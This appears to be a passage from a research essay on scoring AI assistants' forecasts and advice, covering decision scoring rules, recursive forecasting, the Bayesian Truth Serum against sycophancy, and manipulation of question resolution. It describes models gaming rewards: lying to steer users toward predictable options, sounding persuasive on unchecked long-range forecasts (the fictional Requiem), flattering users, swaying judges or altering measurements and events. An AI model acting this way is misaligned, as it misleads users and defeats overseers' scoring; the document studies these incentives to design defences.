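### Substitutes that a resolver could settle

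The table gives an example of each main kind of unresolvable question, along with a substitute that a resolver could settle.

| Kind | What a user might ask | Possible substitute | What it captures | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | Is my café a good idea? | Will the café still be open in two years? | Whether the business can survive | Whether the owner will think it was worth the work |
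| Value judgement | Is it wrong to move my father into a care home? | What share of people in this country would find it acceptable? | Common opinion | Whether common opinion is right |
| Counterfactual | Would I have got the job if I'd asked for less money? | How often do similar applicants who ask for less get an offer? | How such applicants usually do | What this employer would have done |
| Late | Will my pension last until I'm 90? | Will the fund be above its projected value in three years? | Early signs of a shortfall | Most of the risk, such as a crash in 20 years |

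A developer can make most vague questions precise, but only by choosing one of several meanings. Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a poor question, and suggests asking for the country's 2050 score in the *Freedom in the World* report instead. That score will be easy to look up, but a country could lose a lot of political freedom without collapsing.

For the value judgement, the substitute replaces the user's opinion with everyone's. This removes the incentive to flatter one particular user, but it rewards the assistant for knowing what is popular, even though the user asked what is right. It may be better to leave the judgement unscored and score the facts behind it, such as the chance that a frail man living alone will have a serious fall within a year. But with the judgement unscored, the assistant could still tell the user whatever they wanted to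 hear about their duty.

Comparing two resolvable forecasts can give the wrong answer to a counterfactual question, even when both forecasts are honest. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021) gives the example of predicting COVID-19 deaths with and without a mask mandate. Suppose a severe wave and a mild one are equally likely, and the government imposes a mandate in 80% of severe waves and 20% of mild ones. A severe wave kills 500,000 people without a mandate and 450,000 with one, while a mild wave kills 100,000 without a mandate and 90,000 with one. An honest forecaster should predict 378,000 deaths if there is a mandate and 180,000 if there isn't, even though the mandate cuts deaths by a tenth in either kind of wave.

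An assistant could make the same mistake with personal advice. People who hire a divorce lawyer may have longer disputes than those who don't, because people with bad disputes hire lawyers. A model could accurately forecast the length of disputes in both groups and still wrongly discourage users from getting legal help. Karger and colleagues avoid this confusion by asking what would happen if the government imposed the policy immediately, with everything else the same. That makes the question clearer, but no one can observe the world both with and without the policy, so they scored forecasters against each other's forecasts instead of an outcome.

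The developer may have retired the model by the time a late question resolves. Chandak and colleagues considered even ordinary news events too slow to wait for. Past events avoid the wait, but the model must not have already read about them, which limits hindsight to a few years. *Freedom in the World* scores and pension projections are attempts at early proxies, but good proxies are rare. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) describes the same difficulty for much larger risks: "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

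### How often carefully written questions fail

Even professional question writers sometimes write questions that can't be resolved. Metaculus annulled 30 of the original 327 questions in its spring 2026 bot tournament, or about 9%. It also dropped one of the 100 questions it had given to the Pros because of an ambiguity. Metaculus distinguishes two kinds of failure and scores neither. It marks a question "ambiguous" if no one can establish what happened, and "annulled" if the facts are clear but the question doesn't fit them, for example because one of its assumptions turned out to be false.

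Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, put Metaculus's historical annulment rate at about 8%. They built a system in which AI agents search the web, write questions and check each other's work. The agents wrote 14,073 questions, and 1,499 remained after the system removed weak questions and duplicates. A human forecaster then resolved 100 of these and annulled three because the necessary data weren't available. In one case, a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection.

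Bosse and colleagues estimate an annulment rate of about 4% for their system, but their sample is small and the true rate could be as high as 8%. The comparison also favours their system because all its questions were due to resolve within about three months, and Metaculus points out that questions are harder to write when they resolve further in the future.

Resolving questions takes work too. The human forecaster needed 13 minutes per question, even with AI help. At that rate, checking the 52,000 questions in Chandak and colleagues' training set would take more than 11,000 hours. The automated resolver got four of the 100 questions wrong, including two it should have annulled.

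These failure rates apply to questions that someone had selected because they looked resolvable. Far more fail before selection. Chandak and colleagues' checking model rejected 60% of the candidate questions. Users don't write their questions with a resolver in mind.

Dropping questions that fail to resolve can also bias the sample that remains. Metaculus warns about questions that can realistically resolve only as "yes" or be annulled. Suppose users suspect their business partners of stealing, and 20% of them are right. Half of the real thefts are eventually discovered, but only one in ten innocent partners can ever prove their innocence. Of 100 suspicions, 10 resolve as true and 8 as false. A model scored on those 18 would do best by assigning a 56% probability of theft. It would be perfectly calibrated on the questions that resolved, but it would support users' suspicions far too often,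 because only 20% of all the suspicions are correct.

### Why advice is hard to score

Advice is hard to score even when its result is easy to observe, because users see only the result of the option they chose. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) includes an example from Othman and Sandholm that fits an assistant well. Suppose a user can apply for only one of two grants, and the assistant believes the user has a 50% chance of getting grant A and a 25% chance of getting grant B. The user will apply for whichever grant the assistant gives the higher chance, and the developer will evaluate the forecast for that grant with the log score.

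If the assistant honestly says 50% for grant A and 25% for grant B, the user applies for grant A and the assistant's average score is −0.69. If it lies and says 20% for grant A, the user applies for grant B and the average score is −0.56. The lie scores better because a 25% chance is easier to forecast well than a 50% chance. No one will discover the lie, since the user never applied for grant A. The Brier score also favors the lie, with an average loss of 0.19 compared with 0.25 for honesty.

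Rewarding only improvements on an earlier forecast doesn't solve this. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one-third. If the expert reports this honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the forecast for wind hasn't improved. If the expert claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which is the worse choice, and the expert earns an average of 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

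The incentive to steer appears when the model trains on decisions that real or simulated users make after reading its advice. A developer can avoid this by training on past decisions, which the model's forecasts can't have affected. But the people who chose each option may have differed from the start, as with the divorce lawyers.

### Random choices and shares in the result

A decision scoring rule takes into account how a forecast affects the choice as well as how accurate it is. Chen and colleagues proved that a rule of this kind can reward honesty about every option, whatever the forecasts, only if every option has some chance of being the one chosen. Otherwise the forecaster has no reason to be accurate about an option that nobody will ever test. The developer then divides the ordinary score by the probability of the choice:

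decision score = score for the chosen option / probability of choosing that option.

If the user picks the option with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other option 5% of the time, scores for the other option are multiplied by 20 to make up for how rarely they occur. On average, the forecaster gets the same score as if the user had tried both options, so it gains nothing by steering the choice. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare equally for all the questions if any of them might be marked and the ones less likely to be marked carry more weight.

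Choosing at random is a reasonable way to test two subject lines for a newsletter, but in medicine it would mean deliberately giving some patients the treatment that looks worse. Making the random choice less often reduces the harm but makes training noisier. If it happens one time in a hundred, its score is multiplied by 100, so a single lucky or unlucky outcome can dominate a training batch.

Random choices aren't necessary if the developer asks only for a recommendation and a prediction of how well it will turn out. But Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* shows that an ordinary proper score on that prediction gives the expert an incentive to recommend actions with predictable outcomes, even bad ones. If the best action could lead to any of several outcomes with equal probability, and another action is certain to end badly, the expert gets a perfect score by recommending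 the bad action and predicting failure. Similarly, an assistant could advise everyone against applying for jobs and correctly predict that they won't get them.

Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that the proper rules work like shares in the user's project. If the expert gains whenever the user does, the best recommendation is also the most profitable one. Offering the shares at a range of prices gives the expert a reason to reveal what they are worth, since it pays to buy only until the price exceeds the expected value. One such rule pays

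uy − u²/2,

where u is the predicted value of following the advice and y is the value the user actually gets. If the true average is m, the expected payment is half of m² − (u − m)², which is highest for the best advice with an honest prediction. If a successful application is worth 1 and a failed one 0, an honest recommendation of grant A earns 0.125 on average, and one of grant B earns 0.031.

Doubling this score and setting y to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one gives the RLCR reward. The method that stopped models from choosing nonsense answers can therefore also stop them from choosing bad advice with predictable results.

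Someone has to assign a number to how well things went for the user. Money is fairly easy to count. For a career change, the obvious measure is how satisfied the user feels a year later, which brings approval back into the reward. Hudson adds that the method can fail if the outcome changes what the user values or can honestly report. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that the rule can't give a strict incentive for honesty about anything else in the outcome, such as the chance of a particular side effect, without distorting the recommendation.

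Hudson's own solution keeps the ordinary forecasts but uses two or more forecasters. Each one's reward is its score minus the average score of the others. If a forecaster steers the user towards a predictable option, every forecaster's score rises, so it gains nothing relative to the rest. Hudson proved that the user can then always choose the best option and get an honest forecast for it, without ever choosing at random. In a small simulated environment, this kind of training also removed manipulative behaviour that models had already learned. But the main proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, and several copies of one assistant might make the same mistake.

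GRPO already subtracts the group's average score, which gives Hudson's reward up to a constant factor. This helps only if the developer combines the whole group's forecasts into one decision and scores them all on that decision's outcome. If each sampled reply goes to a separate simulated user, a reply that steers its user towards a predictable option can still score above the group's average.

### Accurate about next week, persuasive about next year

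Premise 5 matters most where the developer has no score to offer. In *Recursive forecasting*, an April 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Arun illustrates the danger with a fictional model called Requiem. In the story, set in 2032, Requiem's forecasts for the next week or two are extremely well calibrated, and its one-month forecasts are better than those of the best human forecasters. In August, a user asks about an election in November. Requiem's reasoning is more polished and confident than usual, but events soon depart from its answer. By October, the user has noticed the same thing with several other long-range questions.

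Requiem could have made better long-term forecasts than it did. During training, its developer could check only the forecasts that resolved within about a month, and a reward model graded the longer-term ones immediately. Requiem therefore learned to be accurate on short-term questions and to sound convincing on long-term ones, which it could identify from the date in the question.

The story describes a real risk in the weak form of the proposal, which uses scores where questions resolve and approval everywhere else, though it is not evidence that this happens. The strong form doesn't reward anything on long-range questions, including persuasiveness, so the model would have to rely on habits learned from questions that resolve sooner. Those habits seem to carry over to some extent, since RLCR improved calibration on unfamiliar datasets. But that experiment didn't use approval to reward a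 different habit on the unfamiliar questions, as the weak form would.

A developer could test for the problem using past events. They would train a model on real outcomes for questions that resolve within a month and on a reward model's scores for questions that take longer, then check its forecasts over both periods against what happened. Accuracy normally declines gradually as the forecast period gets longer. A sudden drop just after one month would suggest that the model had learned two different ways of answering.

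### Recursive forecasting

As a remedy, Arun proposes breaking one long forecast into a chain of short ones, each predicting the next. For the election, the chain would work as follows.

1. On 7 August, the model predicts what it will say on 7 September about its own 7 October forecast.
2. On 7 September, it predicts its 7 October forecast. The developer compares this with the August prediction and rewards the August prediction for being close.
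3. On 7 October, it forecasts the election itself. The developer uses this forecast to score the September prediction.
4. On 7 November, the result of the election determines the score for the October forecast.

Suppose the model gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning in August's forecast, 66% in September's and 80% in October's, and the candidate wins. If the loss is the squared difference between each forecast and the next, with the last forecast compared to the outcome, the losses are 0.0036, 0.0196 and 0.04. Each reward arrives within a month.

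The method relies on honest probabilities not drifting in a predictable direction. Suppose that in August, October's news is equally likely to justify a forecast of 80% or 40%. The best prediction of the October forecast is then 60%, which is also the right probability for the election in August. If the October forecast were predictably wrong, training would push the model to correct the error, because that forecast is scored against the real result. Predicting the next forecast accurately therefore amounts to predicting the election accurately.

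Arun compares this to temporal-difference learning, an established reinforcement learning method that also uses later estimates to correct earlier ones. Its rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)],

where V(s) is the current estimate, V(s′) the next one, r any reward received in between, γ a discount on the future and α the size of the correction. In the election example there is no reward in between and no discount, so r is 0 and γ is 1. If α is 0.1, the September forecast of 66% raises the August estimate from 60% to 60.6%. A later forecast is also usually a less noisy target than the result, which can only be 0 or 1.

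Temporal-difference learning makes a model better at predicting, while recursive forecasting is mainly meant to get good long-range forecasts from a model that can already make them but has had no reason to. If the developer explains the scheme and the model cares about its score, the method might work before any further training. Arun presents recursive forecasting as a proposal and reports no experiments.

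### How a bias grows along the chain

A small bias can grow as it passes from one forecast to the next. Suppose the model is slightly biased toward optimistic answers, as if 0.1 times the reported probability were added to its reward. Under the Brier score, this raises each report five percentage points above what the model actually expects. If the honest probability is 60%, the model reports 65% in October. In September it correctly expects that 65% and reports 70%, and in August it reports 75%.

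Arun notes that the bias grows linearly under the Brier score and exponentially under the log score. For unlikely events, the exponential bias can still be smaller. With a bias of 0.2 and an honest probability of 2%, the forecast after three steps is 32% under the Brier score and about 4% under the log score. After ten steps, the Brier forecast is 100% and the log forecast is about 15%.

Some errors don't grow. If the model knows little about elections, its October forecast will be weaker, but the earlier steps needn't add to the error. Training should also reduce a bias that does grow, because the developer can penalise the difference between the August forecast of 75% and the September forecast of 70%.

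A constant bias is harder to spot. If the model says 75% in all three months when the correct figure is 60%, the first two comparisons show no error. Only the election can expose the bias, and only over many similar questions. The chain therefore still needs the real result, and doesn't make it arrive sooner. For a pension that has to last 30 years, the model could get its first reward next month, but for decades it would be checked only against its own later forecasts. A developer could partly get round this by including similar pensions that are already near their end, so that corrections learned there gradually reach the earlier forecasts.

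### What the method requires

Recursive forecasting also needs a trustworthy measurement at the end of the chain. Arun's example is a forecast of which technique will be best at detecting hidden flaws in AI systems. If the developer tests the techniques on models with deliberately planted flaws, the forecaster can be expected to recommend whichever technique finds the planted flaws, even if it misses real ones. The developer must also keep control of the reward until the last step, which rules out forecasts about whether AI systems will take that control away. Finally, as with any scored forecast, the forecast must not substantially affect the result.

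Arun also warns against training another model to maximise these forecasts. If a developer rewards an assistant whenever the chain predicts that a user will be satisfied in a year, training can reinforce replies that raise the prediction, or that influence how the developer will measure satisfaction, without helping the user.

Finally, the forecasting model has to expect the developer to follow through. If a reader seems likely to grade the answer today and nobody seems likely to check it in September, the model has the same incentive as Requiem to sound impressive. Developers would need a record of returning to score forecasts as promised.

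Even a model that believes the promise may not respond to it. The scheme is designed for a model that mainly wants a high reward soon after answering, and it works by changing which answers earn that reward. But a model may care about pleasing the user for its own sake, and Arun says in a footnote that recursive forecasting would not help with that kind of sycophancy. Training on the errors in the chain might still weaken the habit, as it should weaken a bias towards optimism. Explaining the scheme to the model would not, because the model would still want to please the user who asked in August.

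## Scoring answers against other answers

Peer prediction scores an answer by its relation to other respondents' answers, so unlike recursive forecasting, it doesn't need a real result at the end of the chain. A developer could in principle use it on value judgements, counterfactuals and other questions that never resolve. If it rewarded truth as reliably as scoring against outcomes does, premise 4 would hardly matter, because almost any question could be scored.

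Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 methods of this kind and considers proper scoring rules superior whenever the truth is available. A proper score makes honesty the best strategy whatever anyone else reports, whereas peer prediction does so only if the others are honest too, and respondents can collude. Lehmann adds that a proper score keeps its properties even when checking is unlikely. A developer who can investigate only one question in twenty can pick it at random after the model has answered all twenty, and honesty remains the best strategy on every one. That leaves peer prediction for questions that nobody could settle at a reasonable cost.

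The simplest version rewards respondents for giving the same answer. In a computer game from 2004, two players saw the same picture and scored if they typed the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does best to type "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species. Rewarding matches therefore encourages players to guess the common answer. If every copy of an assistant has read the same confident message from a user, the copies may match by repeating the user's answer.

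### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, published in 2004, pays for answers that are more common than the respondents expected. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of the group will give each answer. Someone who gives answer k then scores

log(x_k / y_k) + sum over all answers j of x_j log(p_j / x_j),

where x is the share of the group that gave an answer, y is the group's average prediction of that share (a geometric average), and p is the respondent's own prediction. The part before the plus sign is the answer score. The rest is the prediction score, which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

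Suppose 60% of a group say "true", but everyone predicted that 80% would. Saying "true" scores log(0.6/0.8), about −0.29, and saying "false" scores log(0.4/0.2), about 0.69. Everyone also loses 0.10 for the inaccurate prediction. The minority answer scores higher because it is more common than anyone predicted.

This can reward honesty because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Suppose the share who privately think "true" is either 70% or 30%, and the two are equally likely beforehand. Someone who thinks "true" will give the higher share a 70% chance and predict that 58% of the group will say "true". Someone who thinks "false" will predict 42%. If everyone answers honestly and the share is 70%, "true" scores 0.28 and "false" scores −0.43. If the share is 30%, the two scores are reversed. A person who thinks "true" can expect to score 0.07 on average by saying so and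 −0.22 by saying "false", even though nobody has looked up the answer. This reasoning applies to a large group whose members all start with the same expectations.

Experiments with people give little evidence about the formula because, as Lehmann points out, most researchers simply told participants that honesty would earn them the most. The announcement works fairly well. In one experiment, people said they would give away 77% of their earnings when the question was hypothetical, and 47% when researchers had told them that honesty pays. People who really had to give up the money gave 44%. But this shows the effect of the announcement, which might have worked with any formula.

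In a more worrying experiment with another form of peer prediction, participants played many rounds and could see what each combination of answers would pay. They soon coordinated on untruthful answers that paid more, and they were less honest than people paid a fixed fee. Reinforcement learning resembles this experiment more than the others, because training can adapt a model to whatever a formula rewards, even if the model doesn't understand the formula.

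### Using the score against sycophancy

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, an August 2026 study from Cornell University, used the Truth Serum as a GRPO reward. The researchers had ChatGPT draft 1,000 true/false questions on subjects such as science, health and common myths, then checked them. Each question came with a statement of a user's opinion. They used 800 questions for training, 100 for deciding when to stop training and 100 for the final test.

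For each training question, SmolLM3-3B wrote 64 replies after reading the user's opinion. Each reply contained an answer and a prediction of the percentage of people who would say "true". The researchers treated the replies as respondents and scored them against each other, without using the correct answers. They then measured how often adding the user's opinion to a test question changed the model's answer. This rate fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%.

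The prediction score matters because the answer score can reward flattery when predictions don't account for it. Suppose 30% of replies would honestly say "true", but the user insists on "true" and half of all replies follow the user regardless. Then 65% say "true". If the replies had predicted 30%, as though none would flatter, "true" scores 0.77 and "false" scores −0.69. Once the predictions rise to 65%, that bonus disappears. Honest answers can then keep an advantage because, unlike answers copied from the user, they carry information about the other replies, as in the example with shares of 70% and 30%.

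The researchers proved that, in a large enough group with accurate predictions, honest answers score higher than sycophantic ones on average across questions. They also expected flips to rise early in training, while the predictions were still poor. Flips did rise early in four of the five runs that used some form of the Truth Serum.

The table compares the rewards and methods tried on SmolLM3-3B. It gives changes in percentage points, measured with a prompt that asks only for an answer.

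| Reward or method | Uses correct answers? | Flips | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Truth Serum | No | −19 | +13 |
| Answer score only | No | +24 | −29 |
| Prediction score only | No | −14 | +11 |
| Answer score counted double | No | −14 | +12 |
| Prediction score counted double | No | −21 | +16 |
| Peer Truth Serum | No | −15 | +14 |
| Robust Truth Serum | No | +11 | −13 |
| Robust Truth Serum, fixed total payment | No | 0 | −5 |
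| One point for a correct answer | Yes | −18 | +17 |
| Imitating correct answers | Yes | −23 | +22 |
| Pinpoint tuning | Yes | −21 | +19 |
| SMART | Yes | −6 | 0 |

Pinpoint tuning adjusts only the parts of the network most responsible for sycophancy, and SMART trains on reasoning found by a search. With 100 test questions and one run per method, differences of a few points mean little. The full Truth Serum did about as well as the best methods that use correct answers, which is impressive because its reward involves no fact-checking. It needed about 80 times as much computation as imitation or pinpoint tuning, mainly because the model wrote 64 replies to each question. For true/false questions like these, looking up the answers would take fewer resources.

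The results only partly matched the theory. With the answer score alone, the model collapsed onto one answer, as the researchers had expected, since nothing kept its predictions accurate. But the prediction score alone worked nearly as well as the full reward, even though it doesn't depend on the reply's own answer. One possible reason is that the prompt itself discouraged agreement by promising a reward for answers more common than expected, but the researchers didn't test this.

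The results for two other forms of peer prediction are also surprising. The Peer Truth Serum worked and the Robust Truth Serum failed, even though the Robust version has a stronger guarantee of honesty in small groups. The Peer Truth Serum rewards a reply for matching another reply, and rewards it more if the model has rarely given that answer to the question before. The researchers suspect that this extra reward for rare answers reduces sycophancy. But the Robust version compares each reply with only two others, so its rewards are much noisier, and the noise alone could explain its failure.

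Four other small models benefited less on the true/false test. Flips fell by 9 points for Phi-3 and rose by 1 to 3 points for Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Late in training, Phi-3 also began giving the same answer every time. The stopping rule chose this version because a model that always gives the same answer never flips, so the researchers had to use the correct answers to pick an earlier version. In conversations with five rounds of pressure, all five models held their positions longer, but the improvement was statistically significant for only three. In two of the three kinds of conversation, a model that never varied its answer also scored well.

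The theory also has gaps. The proof compares average rewards and doesn't show that GRPO will converge on honesty. On a single question, flattery can earn a higher reward, especially when most replies would have agreed with the user anyway. The score also doesn't distinguish honesty from its exact opposite. If every reply swapped "true" and "false", and the predictions changed to match, the rewards would be the same. The researchers rely on the model starting out mostly honest, so that it would have to pass through lower rewards to reach the inverted pattern.

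### Predicting better-informed forecasters

Karger and colleagues developed reciprocal scoring for policy questions, such as how many deaths a mask mandate would prevent. They divide skilled forecasters into two groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and report honestly, each person's best prediction of that median should be close to their own best estimate of the answer.

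They tested the idea on 1,284 people recruited online, who each worked through ten forecasting tasks. One group earned money for accuracy against real outcomes, another was rewarded for predicting the forecasts of superforecasters, and a third had no incentive to be accurate. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the third. This is good evidence that a trusted forecast can stand in for an outcome, but weaker evidence for reciprocal scoring, because the superforecasters weren't trying to predict the participants. As Lehmann notes, they were scored against real outcomes.

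In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of the effects of 13 COVID-19 policies. The teams' medians were similar, but nobody could observe the true effects.

Forecasters may also agree because none of them made much effort. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, where they win a prize only if all three agree. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling, and they would win in each case. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, their best choice is to do it too.

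When training an assistant, a copy of the model that hasn't seen the user's opinion could play Anna's role. This would remove the reward for flattery, but it would also discourage the assistant from learning from the user. Suppose the public evidence supports a 30% chance that a rival shop will close, and something the user saw at the shop justifies raising it to 45%. The assistant does best by matching the other copy, so it would say 30% if the copy hasn't seen the conversation and says 30%, or 80% if the copy has seen it and flatters the user with that number.

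Karger and colleagues address the problem of private information by using large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. But 50 copies of a model with the same search results don't have independent chances, and none of them can look up what the user saw in the shop.

### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, have forecasters report one after another, each seeing all the earlier forecasts. After every report, the market has a small chance of closing. The last few forecasters get a flat fee, and the final forecast determines what everyone else earns. Someone who moves the forecast from a to b earns

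r log(b / a) + (1 − r) log((1 − b) / (1 − a)),

where r is the final forecast. Moving it from 50% to 70% earns 0.17 if the final forecast is 80%, and loses 0.09 if it is still 50%.

The final forecaster has seen everyone's reports, so has more information than any earlier one. If enough people with new information follow an earlier forecaster, that forecaster can't do much to sway the final forecast and does best by reporting honestly. If everybody repeats the same number, the forecast doesn't move, so nobody earns anything from the score. A group that consistently swapped "yes" and "no" could still earn rewards, as with the Truth Serum.

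The proof requires forecasters to start with the same beliefs and to have separate pieces of evidence that are independent of each other once the true answer is fixed. Copies of one model easily meet the first requirement but may not meet the second. If they all share a misconception, later copies will confirm an earlier copy's mistake. A developer could give each copy different documents, but the copies might still all misread them in the same way.

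Srinivasan and colleagues report no experiments. Lehmann's review covers two tests of self-resolving markets. In one, the market was as accurate as an ordinary market, and in the other it was slightly less accurate. In another case, psychologists traded on whether published findings would replicate. The replications took so long that the organisers paid out according to the final prices, which correctly predicted 75% of the results. But the traders had expected to be paid based on the real results, so they had the usual reason to be accurate.

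### When every copy makes the same mistake

The main objection to all these methods is that answers can agree and still be wrong. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, asked five open models yes/no questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. They collected 25 answers per question from each model and tried several ways of combining them. None was consistently more accurate than a single answer, and on the questions about future events, all of them did about as well as guessing.

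The models often made the same mistakes. They agreed somewhat even when given random characters and told to choose A, B, C or D, with correlations of up to 0.35 between models. They were also better at predicting what other models would say than at judging whether an answer was correct. This is a problem for peer prediction, which rewards models for predicting each other's answers.

Using models from different companies helps, but less than the number of models suggests. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten models acting as judges. Together, the ten gave about as much information as 3.5 independent judges (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21)). Errors were even more strongly correlated among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

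Agreement can still be useful where models are usually right. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were never unanimously wrong on 530 mathematics problems. On 198 hard science questions, they were unanimously wrong four times, not counting two marking errors. Those four mistakes came from shared assumptions, and no score based only on the models' agreement could have caught them.

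A defender of the Truth Serum can reply that it rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, so consensus alone earns nothing. Suppose 80% of people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and predict that 95% will agree. The other 20% know that it is Harrisburg and predict that 80% will get it wrong. On average, people expect only 8% to reject Philadelphia, but 20% do. The correct answer is therefore more common than predicted, and the Truth Serum rewards it even though most people are wrong.

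This works only if some respondents know the truth and expect the others to miss it. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested a rule that picks the surprisingly common answer, and found that its picks tended to be right on some sets of questions and wrong on others. On 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, reversing the rule gave the right answer 80% of the time. That figure probably overstates the danger, since the exam's creators had screened out questions that leading models could already answer. But the rule still can't replace a resolver, because whether it favours right or wrong answers changes with the subject.

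### Keeping a model to its own answer

The Cornell results and the objection are compatible because they concern different mistakes. When a user's opinion sways a model from a correct answer it would otherwise give, some of the 64 replies will probably still contain that answer. These replies have the same role as the people who know about Harrisburg. When the model repeats a myth even without pressure from the user, there may be no such replies. In the Cornell experiment, accuracy under pressure rose by 13 points, while accuracy without the user's opinion fell by 2. The training seems to have helped the model keep giving correct answers under pressure, without adding new knowledge.

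The Truth Serum therefore addresses only the part of agreement bias in which a model gives an answer that differs from its own best judgement. It can't correct a false belief that the model shares with the user. It might also make the model keep a false belief when the user is right, and the Cornell measure wouldn't reveal this, because it counts a change from a wrong answer to a right one as a flip.

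Even within that part, the theory assumes that the user's opinion changes the model's answer but not its judgement. Some replies in the Cornell study fit this description, arguing for one answer and then giving the opposite. But *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* found that models deferred to the user about as often when told the user would never see the answer. If the user's claim has changed the model's judgement, the Truth Serum gives the model no reason to change it back.

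It also doesn't replace a score for calibration. The model learns to predict the percentage of its own replies that say "true", which measures consistency, so a model that wrongly says "true" every time should predict 100%.

Scoring answers against other answers is most promising for questions with no correct answer to look up, such as whether someone was wrong to break a promise. On such questions, it could discourage an assistant from changing its view to suit each user, though a consistent view may still be a bad one. For factual questions, a developer would do better to score a random sample of answers against the facts.

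## How the resolution of a question can be manipulated

Scoring a random sample of answers against the facts works only if the record of those facts is sound. Premise 6 is that neither the model nor anyone else can easily influence how a question resolves. They could do so in four ways: choosing or wording the question to suit the forecast, swaying the resolver, altering the measurement the resolver relies on, or changing the event itself.

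A model's training setup determines which of these methods it can use. The table is based on what the model has access to in each setup, not on experiments.

| Route | Past questions | Live questions | Agent that acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing or wording the question | Open if the model picks or words its own claims | Open on the same condition | Open on the same condition |
| Swaying the resolver | Open if a judge reads the reply | Open if a judge reads the reply | Open, since the agent may contact the judge or the judge's sources |
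| Altering the measurement | Closed | Closed to the model, open to other people | Open |
| Changing the event | Closed | Open if people who can affect the event see the forecast | Open |

Questions about the past are the safest, because nothing a model writes today can change the 2020 rice harvest. If the developer also fixes the wording and looks up the answers in a reliable key, the model has no way to influence the resolution, although answers can still leak into the questions. With live questions, the main new risk is that the forecast changes the event. An agent that can send emails, spend money or edit web pages may be able to use every method of manipulation, limited mainly by the effort each one takes. Rewording a claim takes no effort, and messaging a resolver takes very little. Most events are hard to change, but a user's own decisions may be an exception.

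A model trained only on past questions might still try to influence events after its release. Hudson suggests this could happen if the model had learned to choose among possible forecasts by their expected score, and was then used where its forecasts could affect outcomes. Competition between developers could have a similar effect. If the models with the best live scores stay in use, some may do so because they happen to influence outcomes, even though training never rewarded them for it.

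### Choosing and wording the question

A forecaster can improve an average score by skipping hard questions. A proof in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* implies that someone with an average Brier score of 0.16 should skip every question with a probability between 20% and 80%, even if they know the probability exactly. An honest forecast of 40%, for example, has an expected loss of 0.24, which would make the average worse. A developer who compares versions of an assistant by their average scores could therefore choose the one that avoids uncertain questions, unless every version is required to answer every question.

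It is hard to word a question so that its resolution can't be disputed. On 15 June 2026, a $345 million Polymarket market on an Iran peace deal was still in dispute over whether an interim agreement met the contract's requirement that the deal be "permanent" (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). Polymarket settles such disputes by a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA, and those who hold more tokens have more votes. A voter who has also bet on the market can therefore help decide whether the bet pays.

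Disputes like this can arise without cheating, but a model that words its own claims could exploit the same vagueness. A lenient resolver might judge "the talks will make lasting progress" true after almost any agreement. The model could give that claim a 95% chance and score well while telling the user very little. To prevent this, the developer should set the wording and the rule for settling the question before the model answers.

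### When a judge settles the question

Under a proper scoring rule, an assistant gets its best expected score by reporting the probability that the resolver will judge a claim true, which can differ from the probability that the claim is true. Random mistakes by the resolver only pull that report towards 50%, but a resolver biased towards what users believe does more harm.

Suppose a user makes a claim that has a 30% chance of being true. The judge accepts 95% of true claims of this kind, but also 45% of false ones. The chance that the judge will accept the claim is

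0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.6.

The best report is therefore 60%, which has an expected Brier loss of 0.24, compared with 0.33 for an honest 30%. Training on these verdicts would teach the model to agree with users too much. If the developer then checked calibration using the same judge, the model would look perfectly calibrated.

The problem gets worse if the judge reads the model's reply. Suppose a confident argument for the claim raises the chance that the judge accepts it to 95%. The model can then report 95% and expect a loss of only about 0.05. The argument improves the score because a persuaded judge is easier to predict, whether or not the claim is true. So a developer who replaces approval with a proper scoring rule can still reward the model for persuading the judge.

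Some of the best evidence that judges can be misled comes from Sharma and colleagues' tests on misconceptions, in which judges often preferred persuasive falsehoods to corrections. Those judges were comparing replies, not ruling on whether a claim was true, so the results don't show how often a resolver would be wrong, but they suggest that a judge who relies on the reply for information is easy to mislead. A judge who already has the answer has a much simpler job, and the small model that graded Chandak and colleagues' forecasts against news articles was rarely wrong.

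Hiding the reply from the judge removes the reward for persuasion but leaves the judge's own leaning. In the example, the best report would still be 60%. A developer who has measured the judge's error rates can convert this back into a probability of truth:

(0.6 − 0.45) / (0.95 − 0.45) = 0.3.

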